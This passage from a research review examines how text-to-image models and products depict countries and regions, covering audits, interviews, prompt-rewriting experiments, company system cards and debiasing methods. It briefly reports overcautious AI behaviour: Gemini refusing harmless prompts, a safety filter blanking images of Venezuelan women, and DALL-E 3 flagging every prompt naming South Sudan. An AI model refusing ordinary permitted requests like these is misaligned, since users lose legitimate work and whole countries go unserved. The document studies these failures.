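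FLUX.1's images looked the wealthiest of all, with an average affluence of 3.82 and maintenance of 4.73, and the gap between rich and poor countries was less apparent. But the diversity of its maintenance ratings was just 0.15, less than half the average for the four models, because nearly everything it drew was in excellent condition. An audit that counted only signs of poverty would miss this lack of variety, and its results would look like progress. Overall diversity was highest in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the four, and lowest in FLUX.1, though the differences were modest. Replacing run-down Nigerian houses with spotless ones makes one stereotype rarer but still doesn't show the range of houses in Nigeria.

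Rich countries have their own stereotyped default. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, asked FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for street-view photographs of each US state, each state capital and simply "USA", with 150 images per prompt. A vision network turned the images into vectors. For each place they calculated the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the images spread around that average, and then the distance between two places:

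d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term compares the typical pictures and the second compares their spread. When states were named individually, their images formed sensible groups. FLUX.1's images of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah, for example, formed a desert group. But the images for "USA" resembled those of urbanised places. For FLUX.1, the closest state to "USA" was New Jersey, at a distance of 332, and the farthest was Hawaii, at 2,595. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Illinois was closest and Arizona farthest.

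Beneduce and colleagues call this a metropolitan stereotype. The label is open to dispute, since most Americans do live in or near cities and the term "street-view" in the prompt favours streets. Both models can draw deserts and small towns when the prompt names the right state, but they leave them out of images of the country as a whole. The models can therefore already produce the variety missing from their default images, which is encouraging for methods that act only when the model generates an image. However, both drew some small state capitals wrongly, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave Olympia, the capital of Washington State, architecture resembling that of ancient Greece.

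*Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent open models in these audits. It tested five model families, including Qwen-Image and HiDream, on 36 subjects, from houses to brides and grooms, for China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Its examples of failure include Kenya shown as wildlife, Nigeria shown as a safari destination, and a mixture of Chinese and Japanese styles. In all five families, when the prompt named no country, the images were closest to those for the United States. Their similarity was 0.892, on a scale where 1 means identical. The next most similar pairs were China and South Korea, at 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria, at 0.864. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order of the three means little.

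The benchmark also tests editing. Seo and colleagues told each model five times in a row to change an image so that it represented a given subject in a given country. The models often used superficial signals such as flags and colour schemes. When asked to restyle a whole scene, they tended to turn non-American targets into drawings or paintings but kept American ones photographic.

### Asking the people portrayed

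In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated images reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Each participant rated 80 images of ten common things, including houses, roads, weddings and flags. Half of the prompts named the participant's country. The images came from DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion, both long since superseded.

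When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39, and only the United States and India scored above 3. Naming the country raised the average to 3.49, with a gain of 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. For prompts that named no country, ratings were higher for more populous countries (a correlation of 0.64) but had no relation to income per person.

These numbers are limited evidence about regional stereotypes. The team approached residents of 88 countries but got enough answers from only 27, of which 15 are in Europe and one, South Africa, is in Africa. The participants also judged resemblance, not stereotyping. When the prompt named the country, Mexicans gave the highest average rating, 3.83. This is compatible with the 99 sombreros because the Mexican participants saw kitchens, parks and beaches from other models, and no portraits, and a model can depict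 a country's places fairly well but its people badly.

Interviews can reveal reactions that ratings miss. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, another older model, in *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024). They had 133 crowdworkers rank images of "a person", but the results tell us little about regions because the prompt named none. They also interviewed 14 users, most of whom saw 50 images of people from their own country. An Egyptian woman objected that the images reduced Egypt to sand, pyramids and sphinxes. A Canadian man of Asian descent saw nobody like himself in the images of Canadians, and a Chinese woman noticed people in face masks, which she attributed to Covid. The safety filter had blacked out eight of the 50 images for "a woman from Venezuela" as too explicit. The Venezuelan interviewee was at first too angry to continue.

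Two of the interviews show how much a person's objection can differ from what a count measures. An Indian man from a city thought it reasonable that most of the pictures showed rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two of the 50 to show city life. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but was upset that none of them looked like her. The stereotype score can't reflect her complaint because it is zero for anything the images show too rarely. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed only one or two people per country and do not present them as typical.

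Communities also disagree among themselves. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues held three workshops with 34 people, most of them self-described experts, and generated images with Google's Gemini app. One group asked for images of children engaging with technology, then of African children, and then of African children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the last image reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant was troubled that the African children looked regimented, as if in school, while the children in the first image seemed to be enjoying a museum. A participant from Lebanon said that such images mirror existing realities.

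Kiden and colleagues had planned to turn a long list of cultural elements, from hairstyles to proverbs, into a benchmark. Participants with a background in cultural studies warned them against a universal test, and others said that some images felt "off" in ways they couldn't put into words. So the team instead developed a procedure in which evaluators write down what they expect before they see any images, generate at least three per prompt, judge them against those expectations and then discuss the results with other people from the same culture. The team tried it with evaluators from eight countries, including Ireland, Pakistan and Uganda. The procedure is slow and produces arguments rather than a score.

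Some harms are visible only to people who know the local rules. In the *PLACES* project, Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, choosing cities outside the biggest centres. Students wrote prompts, saw up to 12 images from several models for each prompt, and submitted the harmful ones. In total, they submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs. They could choose from a standard list of harms, such as stereotypes, violence and sexual content, or pick "other" and explain.

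Many of the failures described in the explanations fit no category on the standard list. A prompt for Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, but the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. A prompt for Diwali, the festival of lights, produced pictures of Holi, the festival of colours. The goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because they associate cats with witchcraft.

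Some of the images students submitted match their prompts and so aren't faults in the model, such as those of a Sikh man smoking in front of the Golden Temple and of Muslims gambling in Mecca. These images may well offend, but they don't show what the model adds on its own, and removing a stereotype would not prevent them. The Diwali and greeting examples are much more relevant because the model filled in a detail and got it wrong.

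### Where the scores and the people disagree

The editing test by Seo and colleagues shows the clearest disagreement between a standard automatic measure and local judgement. Over five rounds of edits, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly, while ratings by reviewers from the country concerned fell sharply.

The published curve averages the reviewers' separate marks for image quality and cultural representation, which weakens this result a little because part of the fall may reflect blurred or distorted pictures. The team also built a culture-aware score, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions drawn from Wikipedia. The score matched the reviewers' choice of the best of four images in 73.8% of cases and the worst in 83.7%, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, the reviewers usually preferred the unedited image, so any score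 that fell with every edit would have done well.

Basu and colleagues had already tried to replace their 540 participants with automatic methods in 2023. They used CLIP to compare each image with a prompt naming the country, and separately used the ratings of DALL-E 2's images to predict those of Stable Diffusion's. Neither method matched the participants' ratings closely enough. Automatic rating has since improved. In *GeoDiv*, Gemini's answers matched the majority answer of human annotators on 86% of questions about visible details, and its affluence ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown. But the team could not find enough participants in Nigeria or Turkey to compare affluence ratings there. Nigeria is one of the three countries that supposedly look poorest, so only Gemini's ratings support that result.

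The choice of judge also settles what counts as a failure:

| Study | Image generators | Who or what judged | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Annotators living in the United States, and CLIP | An attribute on an existing list of stereotypes |
| Basu and colleagues, *GeoDiv* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 3.5, FLUX.1 | Gemini, with human checks | Little variety, or a skew in apparent wealth |
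| Beneduce and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 | Distances between image vectors | Regions missing from the national default |
| Seo and colleagues | Five open model families | Automatic scores, and reviewers from each country | Poor quality or cultural representation |
| Basu and colleagues, 2023 survey | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion | Residents of 27 countries | Little resemblance to their surroundings |
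| Kiden and colleagues | Gemini app | Workshop participants and community evaluators | Whatever they objected to, with reasons |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Several model families | Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India | Harm as the students saw it |

In *ViSAGe*, people living in the United States judged whether a Bangladeshi in an image looked poor. They may have read ordinary rural clothing as a sign of poverty when a Bangladeshi might not have. Hiring local annotators would help, but it would not end disagreement, as the workshop on the Congolese village shows. There is a stronger case for letting the people portrayed choose what to measure, and then counting it in a large sample of images. The large sample is needed because fourteen interviewees can't establish how often a model draws pyramids, even if they can explain why the pyramids are tiresome.

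### When the judge shares the stereotype

Automatic judges learn from web images and captions too, so they may have picked up the same associations as the image generators. When Jha and colleagues had software caption their images of Indians, it reported cows and elephants that were not necessarily in the picture. An error of this sort is worse than random noise, because it occurs more often for the countries already associated with the attribute. The share that an audit reports depends on the judge's errors as follows:

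measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

In an invented example, 5% of a model's images of India and 5% of its images of Italy contain an elephant, and the judge detects 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly reports an elephant in 2% of the other Italian images and 10% of the other Indian images, the measured shares are 6.4% for Italy and 14% for India. The audit would then show a regional difference that came entirely from the judge's errors. Even if the model drew no elephants, the measured share for India would be 10%, so a successful correction could look like a partial one. Conversely, a judge that treats a turban as normal for Iranians might miss some turbans, which would make the measured share too low.

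In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues asked only about generic details (such as the type of road), discarded images that did not show the detail, and let the judge answer "none of the above". These precautions should reduce the false alarms, but they also keep the audit away from the culturally specific details that mattered most to the students in Ghana and India. The team also tried scoring how local or globalised a scene looked. Gemini's scores agreed fairly well with those of people in Japan and Colombia, but less well with those of people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

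### What a finished image cannot reveal

Even a perfect count of stereotyped images, or unanimous agreement among the people portrayed, would not show which part of a system produced a stereotype. The 99 sombreros could have come from the weights of Midjourney's image generator, its text encoder, strong guidance, or words added to the prompt before generation. The pictures would look the same in each case, and Midjourney did not answer Rest of World's questions about its training data. The workshops that used the Gemini app have the same limitation, because participants judged a whole product. With an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, researchers can rule out a hidden rewriting step, but they still can't separate the effects of the text encoder from those of the denoising network by looking at the images.

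The remedy depends on the answer. If the word "sombrero" enters through prompt revision, for example, retraining the image generator would be wasted effort.

For the same reason, auditing a model before and after an intervention can show that a stereotype has been suppressed, but not that it has been removed. FLUX.1 may generate wealthy-looking streets for Nigeria because it no longer associates the country with poverty, or equally because a general tendency to make polished pictures hides the association. In the second case, it would generate dirt roads again if a user asked for an unpolished snapshot.

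## What deployed image products show

Most people use image generators through products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which surround the image model with other software. A company can use that software to correct how the product portrays people without retraining anything. Retraining a large image model takes a lot of computing power, and the company then has to check that nothing else has got worse. A new instruction to the language model that rewrites prompts is only a few lines of text, takes effect immediately and is easy to withdraw. But it doesn't change the image model's weights, so at best it hides a stereotype without removing it from the model.

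### OpenAI's corrections to DALL-E

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a correction of this kind, applied "at the system level" to prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. In internal tests of the correction, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gives no baseline, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It doesn't explain how the correction works, but the correction applies only to certain prompts, which suggests that the underlying model kept its old defaults. OpenAI said it was still studying how DALL-E might reflect biases in its training data. The announcement covers race and gender and gives no results for countries.

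*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI corrected one bias during training. Filtering explicit images out of the training data had made its models sometimes draw more men and fewer women. OpenAI knew which step had made this bias worse, but developers rarely know that about a stereotype a model has picked up from millions of captions.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains the choice more openly for the next model. By default, DALL-E 3 showed too many people who looked white, female and young, and it tended towards a Western point of view. OpenAI therefore instructed ChatGPT, which writes the prompts for DALL-E 3, to describe more varied people when a request didn't specify who to show. It compared six set-ups on how well they met its own guidelines, using scores that are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones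 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, by a specially trained GPT-3.5, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing latency, performance and user experience.

Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI also warns that the rewriting may have its own biases. In one example, a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. She tended to look Asian when the prompt called him Asian, but calling him African had no such effect. So a word added to diversify one person can also change how another looks.

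### Gemini's overcorrection

In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the images were historically wrong or offensive. Google's explanation, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), was that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, for instance when someone asks for football players, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

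Google had built the feature on its Imagen 2 model. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed that model, the language model in front of it or only the instructions, so the episode shows little about what Imagen 2 had learned. It shows more about the correction, which aimed for variety even in settings where there had been hardly any. The real share of an attribute depends on the context, so a correction that ignores context will overshoot wherever that share is close to 0% or 100%. Removing the sombreros from an image of a mariachi band would be the same mistake, because mariachi musicians usually wear them.

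Two months later, Baum and Villasenor (2024) wrote in *Rendering misrepresentation* that recent attempts to reduce bias had backfired. They left open whether changing prompts would ever be enough, or whether developers would be able to fix the training data.

### What prompt revision adds to a place

Neither company's account shows what happened to an individual prompt. Urman and colleagues could examine this because three commercial systems returned the rewritten prompts to programmers. They started with 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", from 14 areas of life, including housing, work and politics. They submitted each subject once in English without naming a place, and once in each of 31 pairings of language and place, such as Italian with "in Italy", for a total of 8,960 prompts. The pairings covered 15 languages. They tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and Google's Imagen 4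 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in March and April 2026.

Some of DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts correct for bias, while others add stereotypes. For "a family", with no place named, the rewritten prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of different ethnic backgrounds, apparently because of OpenAI's instruction to vary people. For an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala, and for a person doing sports in Egypt, it added pyramids in the background.

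The first of the study's two measures, markedness, is how much the rewritten prompt changes when the user names a place. It is calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity between vectors representing the two rewritten prompts, with and without the place. If the revision of "a lawyer in Finland" hardly differs from that of "a lawyer", the score is close to zero. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high.

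A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a kitchen in Egypt should differ from the default. For most pairings, the language changes along with the place, so translation may explain some of the gap between Finland and the United States, whose prompts stayed in English.

The second measure, flattening, averages two percentages. The first is how much of a place's added vocabulary is distinctive, meaning common in prompts for that place and rare in prompts for other places. The second is how many of the 280 prompts receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Only 15% to 22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" were added to 77% to 96% of the prompts, even on subjects like advertising and politics.

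That ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues define flattening as a high value on both shares, but in a plain average, a high value on one can offset a low value on the other. If one place has shares of 20% and 90%, and another has 45% for both, the averages are 55% and 45%, so the first place looks flatter. The geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, would give 42% and 45% and reverse the order. The list of places is also uneven, with only Cameroon from Sub-Saharan Africa and only Mexico from Latin America.

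Neither measure shows whether a word is a stereotype, so the team read the most distinctive words for each place. For Egypt, these included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and for Saudi Arabia, "desert" and "thobe", a long robe. The researchers judged for themselves which words were stereotypes, and they say that people from those places might judge differently.

### From the words to the pictures

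To find out whether these words carry over into the images, Urman and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each product's images. They then compared the 20 most distinctive terms in those descriptions with the 20 most distinctive terms in the rewritten prompts. Across all 31 pairings, the average share of visual terms that were also distinctive in the prompts was 33% for GPT-Image-1.5, 44% for DALL-E 3 and 46% for Imagen 4. This overlap doesn't establish that the prompts caused the content, because an image model might have drawn a pyramid for Egypt even without the word "pyramid" in the prompt.

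A separate experiment tested whether the rewriting was the cause. The team gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. All other settings stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the images had to come from the rewriting.

The rewritten prompts made the images more marked and more flattened. The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2. "Outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, and "cobblestone" and "pub" for the United Kingdom, were distinctive only with the rewritten prompts. Rewritten prompts are more detailed, which may explain part of the rise in the scores, but extra detail alone does not explain why "kangaroo" became distinctive for Australia.

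India was different because the image models themselves added stereotypical details. Even with the original prompts, the descriptions of their images included "bindi", "dhoti" and "curry". Rewriting the prompts added "marigold", "rangoli" (a floor decoration) and "taj". For India on SDXL Lightning, the increase in markedness was not statistically significant. A company would have to correct both the rewriting and the image model to remove all of these details.

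This experiment covered only English-speaking settings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of rewriting it. Rewriting an English prompt added terms such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", while the terms that distinguished translated prompts from English ones had little to do with Switzerland. Neither test included Mexico, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, which have some of the most familiar tropes.

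The experiment used the two open models in place of GPT-Image-1.5, the image model in OpenAI's product. It shows that rewritten text can put a stereotype into a picture, but not how GPT-Image-1.5 would draw Australia from the original prompt. The team also used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite the prompts, partly to save money, and a larger one might add different details.

### Traditional dress in the kitchen and on the pitch

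In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 to show a couple cooking at home and a group playing soccer in a public park for each of 208 countries. He excluded a 209th country, South Sudan, because every prompt that mentioned it triggered a safety flag. He checked every picture for traditional clothing, and the soccer pictures also for clothes that were impractical for the game.

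At least one person wore traditional dress in 52.9% of the cooking images and 27.4% of the soccer images. Players wore impractical clothes in 17.3% of the soccer images overall, but in 52.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. None of the images for North America showed traditional or impractical clothing. Because there was only one image per country and scene, these figures can be used to compare regions but not individual countries.

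The revision step added the word "traditional" to 88.46% of the cooking prompts, while only 4.33% of the soccer prompts contained it. That fits the higher share of traditional dress in the cooking images, but the connection is loose. About 184 cooking prompts contained the word, but only 110 cooking images showed traditional dress, and "traditional" may have described the food in some prompts. In soccer, 57 images showed traditional dress although only nine prompts contained the word, so at least 48 of those images came from prompts without it. Alsudais concludes that revision can't be the only cause. The image model is an obvious candidate, but the rewritten soccer prompts also included ethnic labels such as "African", and added words other than "traditional" could have had the same effect.

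Alsudais used three models, including CLIP and GPT-4.1 mini, to rate how well each image matched its prompt. For the original cooking prompt, which doesn't mention clothing, all three gave higher average scores to the images with traditional dress. A company that used such automatic scores to choose between versions of its product could select the more stereotyped one.

### Pictures of aid and poverty

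Global health and foreign aid organisations publish such pictures to represent real people. In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Global Health* that they had asked Midjourney for Black African doctors treating white children. Midjourney could draw such doctors and suffering white children separately, but when a prompt combined them, it nearly always made the patients Black. The usual remedy of naming what you want therefore failed when the request reversed a familiar image of aid.

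The Guardian reported in October 2025 that aid organisations were using AI-generated images of extreme poverty in their campaigns. In December 2025 it tested Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, released the month before. The prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" almost always produced a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Critics call this the "white saviour" image. Repeating one prompt can't show how common such images are in ordinary use, but it does show that a product released long after Gemini's overcorrection could still produce them.

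### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the fullest recent figures, for GPT-4o's built-in image generator. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 67% of the people it generated looked white, compared with 90% for DALL-E 3, and 79% were men, compared with 86%. These DALL-E 3 figures seem to conflict with the 2023 card, in which the model tended to generate women before OpenAI adjusted its prompt rewriting. The prompts differed, and the rewriting instructions may have too, so the same image model can seem biased towards men in one test and towards women in another.

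None of these figures measures regional stereotypes. The addendum does mention a place in one sample prompt, "A stereotypical Indian person", from a test for unwanted changes. OpenAI expects the image to keep the requested race, and the new generator passed tests of this kind 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL-E 3. The test guards against a failure like Gemini's, but it doesn't show how the product draws an Indian person when the user hasn't asked for a stereotype.

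OpenAI also planned to add more diverse examples to later stages of training, which would change the model's weights. Its next two cards on image generation, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), contain no results showing whether this worked. Both focus on stopping harmful content, such as sexual or violent images.

| Product | Date of card | Results on representation |
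|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023 | Scores for added descriptions of people, and sample images |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Gender, race and skin tone |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) | February 2026 | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | None |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes" and lists blurry small text among its limitations, but not stereotypes. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) has a similar list. Both refer readers to the cards of the underlying Gemini models for more on safety. Google has considered the subject, since its *Imagen 4 Model Card* mentions that specialised teams separate from the developers evaluated representation. Outsiders can't use an internal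 evaluation to judge whether a stereotype has gone, though it can help the developers.

### What an audit can establish when the weights are closed

An audit of a closed product can establish what its users receive. If the product also returns its rewritten prompts, an auditor can go further and split the share of stereotyped images into two parts:

share of images with a sombrero = r · a + (1 − r) · b

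Here r is the share of prompts to which the revision adds a sombrero, a is the share of images with a sombrero when the revised prompt mentions one, and b is the share when it doesn't.

Two hypothetical products could both show a sombrero in 50% of their images for "a Mexican man", but for different reasons. In the first, the prompt revision step adds a sombrero to half of the prompts, and the image model draws one for 96% of those prompts and 4% of the rest. In the second, the revision step never mentions a hat, and the model still draws a sombrero half the time. The companies would need to check the rewritten prompts, not just the finished images, to see that the first should start with its revision step and the second with something else.

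Even then, b is not the image model's own default, because the rest of the rewritten prompt also affects the picture. If the revision often adds "in a grey suit", b may be low only because the suit hides a stereotype. The stereotype could return if the company sells access to the model without the revision step.

Revision can also replace one trope with another. In the experiment by Urman and colleagues, it made "unpaved" rarer in descriptions of images of India but added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. For Mexico, "sombrero" is among the ten most distinctive words that DALL-E 3's revision added, but not among the top ten for GPT-Image-1.5. That list starts with the words for *papel picado*, a cut-paper decoration. Someone who counted only sombreros could miss this change from one narrow picture of Mexico to another.

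Rewritten prompts don't show every intervention made outside the model's weights. When a filter flagged an image as sexual, DALL-E 3 ran the prompt again and used guidance to steer the denoising away from sexual content. A company could steer images away from turbans in the same way, without changing the prompt.

The best test available to outsiders is to vary the prompt revision while keeping the image model fixed. GPT-Image-1.5 allows this in part, because programmers can choose which language model rewrites the prompt. If sombreros appear with some rewriters but not others, the rewritten prompt is the likely source, and if they appear with every rewriter, the image model is. But such access depends on the company. xAI's image generator also rewrites prompts, but the company stopped returning the revised text around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave it out of their audit.

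## Experiments that intervene only when an image is sampled

A sampling-time intervention doesn't change the model's weights, so it can suppress a stereotype in the images but not remove it from the model. If someone turns the intervention off and starts again from the same noise, the model produces the original image again.

These experiments can show how widely a method suppresses stereotypes. A method is of little use if it works only on "a photo of a CEO", but it could help users more than a partly successful edit of the model's weights if it works on thousands of new prompts, at any reasonable setting, without spoiling the images. Three of the studies below concern countries or world regions, and the rest concern gender, race or age.

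### Changing the words

The simplest change is to reword the prompt. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024) replaced prompts such as "bag in Europe" with "European bag". It tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on everyday objects in six world regions and compared the images with photographs from GeoDE. Software separated each object from its background, and the backgrounds differed more between regions than the objects did. Prompts with "in Africa" often produced rural dirt backgrounds and rarely a paved street or a building. The phrase "in Africa" may lead the model to place the object in a landscape.

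The team measured variety by coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close to them. The adjective raised the average coverage of backgrounds from 0.383 to 0.461, and raised coverage in the worst region from 0.278 to 0.423, a gain of 52%. The share of generated backgrounds that resembled a real one fell only slightly, from 0.481 to 0.466, and the objects became slightly more realistic.

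Coverage is a lenient measure, because one generated image of a plain street among many of dirt roads is enough to cover a photograph of a plain street. The worst region may also differ before and after the change. Coverage of objects in the worst region fell slightly, from 0.352 to 0.344. With the original wording, more than 90% of the cars generated for Africa were dirty and rusty, and these averages give no evidence that the adjective fixed this. Still, part of the stereotype came from the phrasing, and that part can be fixed without retraining the model.

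Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, had a language model rewrite the whole prompt, as commercial prompt revision does, but with instructions to avoid stereotypes. They tested 100 prompts, 34 of which named a nationality, on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a portrait of someone confident and smartly dressed in a city. OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether the clothing reinforced a negative stereotype. For nationalities, the share of "yes" answers fell from 0.36 to 0.14. Stability AI Core had the largest drop, from 0.36 to 0.10, and DALL-E 3 ended with the highest share, 0.19.

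One weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and judged the results, although the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 87% of its judgements on nationalities. The questions also don't test whether the images match real life. A set of images that showed every Bangladeshi in a city in smart clothes would get a low score, even though many Bangladeshis live in villages. Barve and colleagues noticed this problem themselves. The new images were more neutral, less specific to the culture, and often showed a group when the user had asked for one person. In prompts about jobs, the setting changed more than the person did. For example, "a musician" was still a Black man with a guitar, but now at a public concert.

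The team also interviewed 17 people in the United States, who often found that the stereotyped images better matched their expectations. One expected a French person to appear in front of narrow streets, balconies and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. In 153 side-by-side choices, which also covered jobs and adjectives, participants preferred the rewritten version 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. A company that tunes its product on user ratings could therefore end up rewarding stereotypes. But the interviews are weak evidence of whether the images are accurate. One participant, unsure what people from Bangladesh look like, thought of Indian friends instead.

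### Changing the encoded prompt

New words can bring new tropes with them. FairImagen, a method by Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, keeps the user's words and changes their encoding. It starts from a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and looks for directions in the encoder's space that preserve meaning but don't separate the groups. To find them, it minimises

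−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Here P holds the directions to keep, Σ records how the encoded prompts vary, and each row of B describes the average encoding of one group. The first term rewards directions that preserve much of the variation between prompts, the second penalises directions that reveal the group, and λ sets the balance between them. For a new prompt with encoding e, the method keeps only PPᵀe, the part of e that lies along the chosen directions.

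By itself, this step makes people look oddly neutral. A male firefighter, for example, lost his beard. FairImagen therefore adds back a random amount of group character, drawn from the spread among real prompts.

On 100 occupation prompts with Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score rose from 0.167 to 0.560 and the race score from 0.193 to 0.389, where 1 means that all groups appear equally often. In the gender test, the match between image and prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.771, and a rating of visual quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541. Naming a different group in each prompt raised the gender score more, to 0.732, and slightly improved visual quality. Fu and colleagues treat that approach as an upper bound because someone has to tailor the prompts by hand.

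Much of FairImagen's gain in gender balance seems to come from its added noise, which puts gender back into the prompt in varying amounts after the method has nominally removed it. In a smaller test, FairImagen scored 0.455 on gender with this noise but only 0.167 with random noise that ignored the groups.

Fu and colleagues did not test regions, and they warn that the method may work less well on prompts with strong cultural or historical ties. The images for "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith" stayed mostly male. They count this as a strength because it avoids the kind of mistake Gemini made. It could equally be a weakness for regional stereotypes, since a model may associate Iranians with turbans as firmly as it associates popes with men, and we can't tell from the strength of an association whether it is accurate.

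### Changing the denoising steps

Fair Diffusion, first released in 2023, was an early attempt to correct the denoising itself. The method adds a term γ to the ordinary guidance formula (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*). This term pushes each step towards one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". The program picks the direction at random for each image, so with a probability of 50%, about half the firefighters it generates should be women. A developer can choose a different probability, which a regional stereotype would usually require.

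Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The median share of women came within four percentage points of 50%, both for jobs where the training images showed mostly women and for jobs where they showed mostly men, though some jobs stayed outside that range. In the published examples, the composition of the pictures hardly changed. The result depended on the wording of γ. Four alternative pairs of descriptions all missed the target range, and instructions with the word "non-binary" gave fragile results. The researchers claim only to control an unfair model, not to have made it fair.

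Fair Diffusion needs someone to name the bias in advance. For geography that is a serious limitation, because nobody can list everything that is too uniform about a model's pictures of West Asia. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, instead steer towards variety in general. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set of n images contains:

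VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that lists the similarity of every pair of images, with each entry divided by n. Two identical images score 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of about 1.38.

The method generates images one after another and remembers the earlier ones. At every fifth denoising step it estimates what the finished image, x̂₀, will look like, and adjusts the direction:

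new direction = usual direction + α · ∇VS(x̂₀, earlier images) − β · ∇VS(x̂₀, real photographs)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the unfinished image that would raise the score fastest. The α term therefore pushes the new image away from earlier ones. The β term has a minus sign, so it pulls the image towards a few real photographs (two in the main experiments) of the same kind of object. Without that pull, the images became more varied but less realistic, with strange shapes and colours, and matched their prompts less well.

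The researchers compared images generated from prompts such as "car in Africa" with GeoDE and with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects at different income levels. Their main measure, F1, combines realism and variety. With the full method, average F1 on GeoDE rose from 0.364 to 0.455, and F1 for Africa, the lowest-scoring region, rose from 0.322 to 0.444. Average F1 on Dollar Street rose from 0.448 to 0.497. Average realism and the match with the prompt also improved slightly on both collections.

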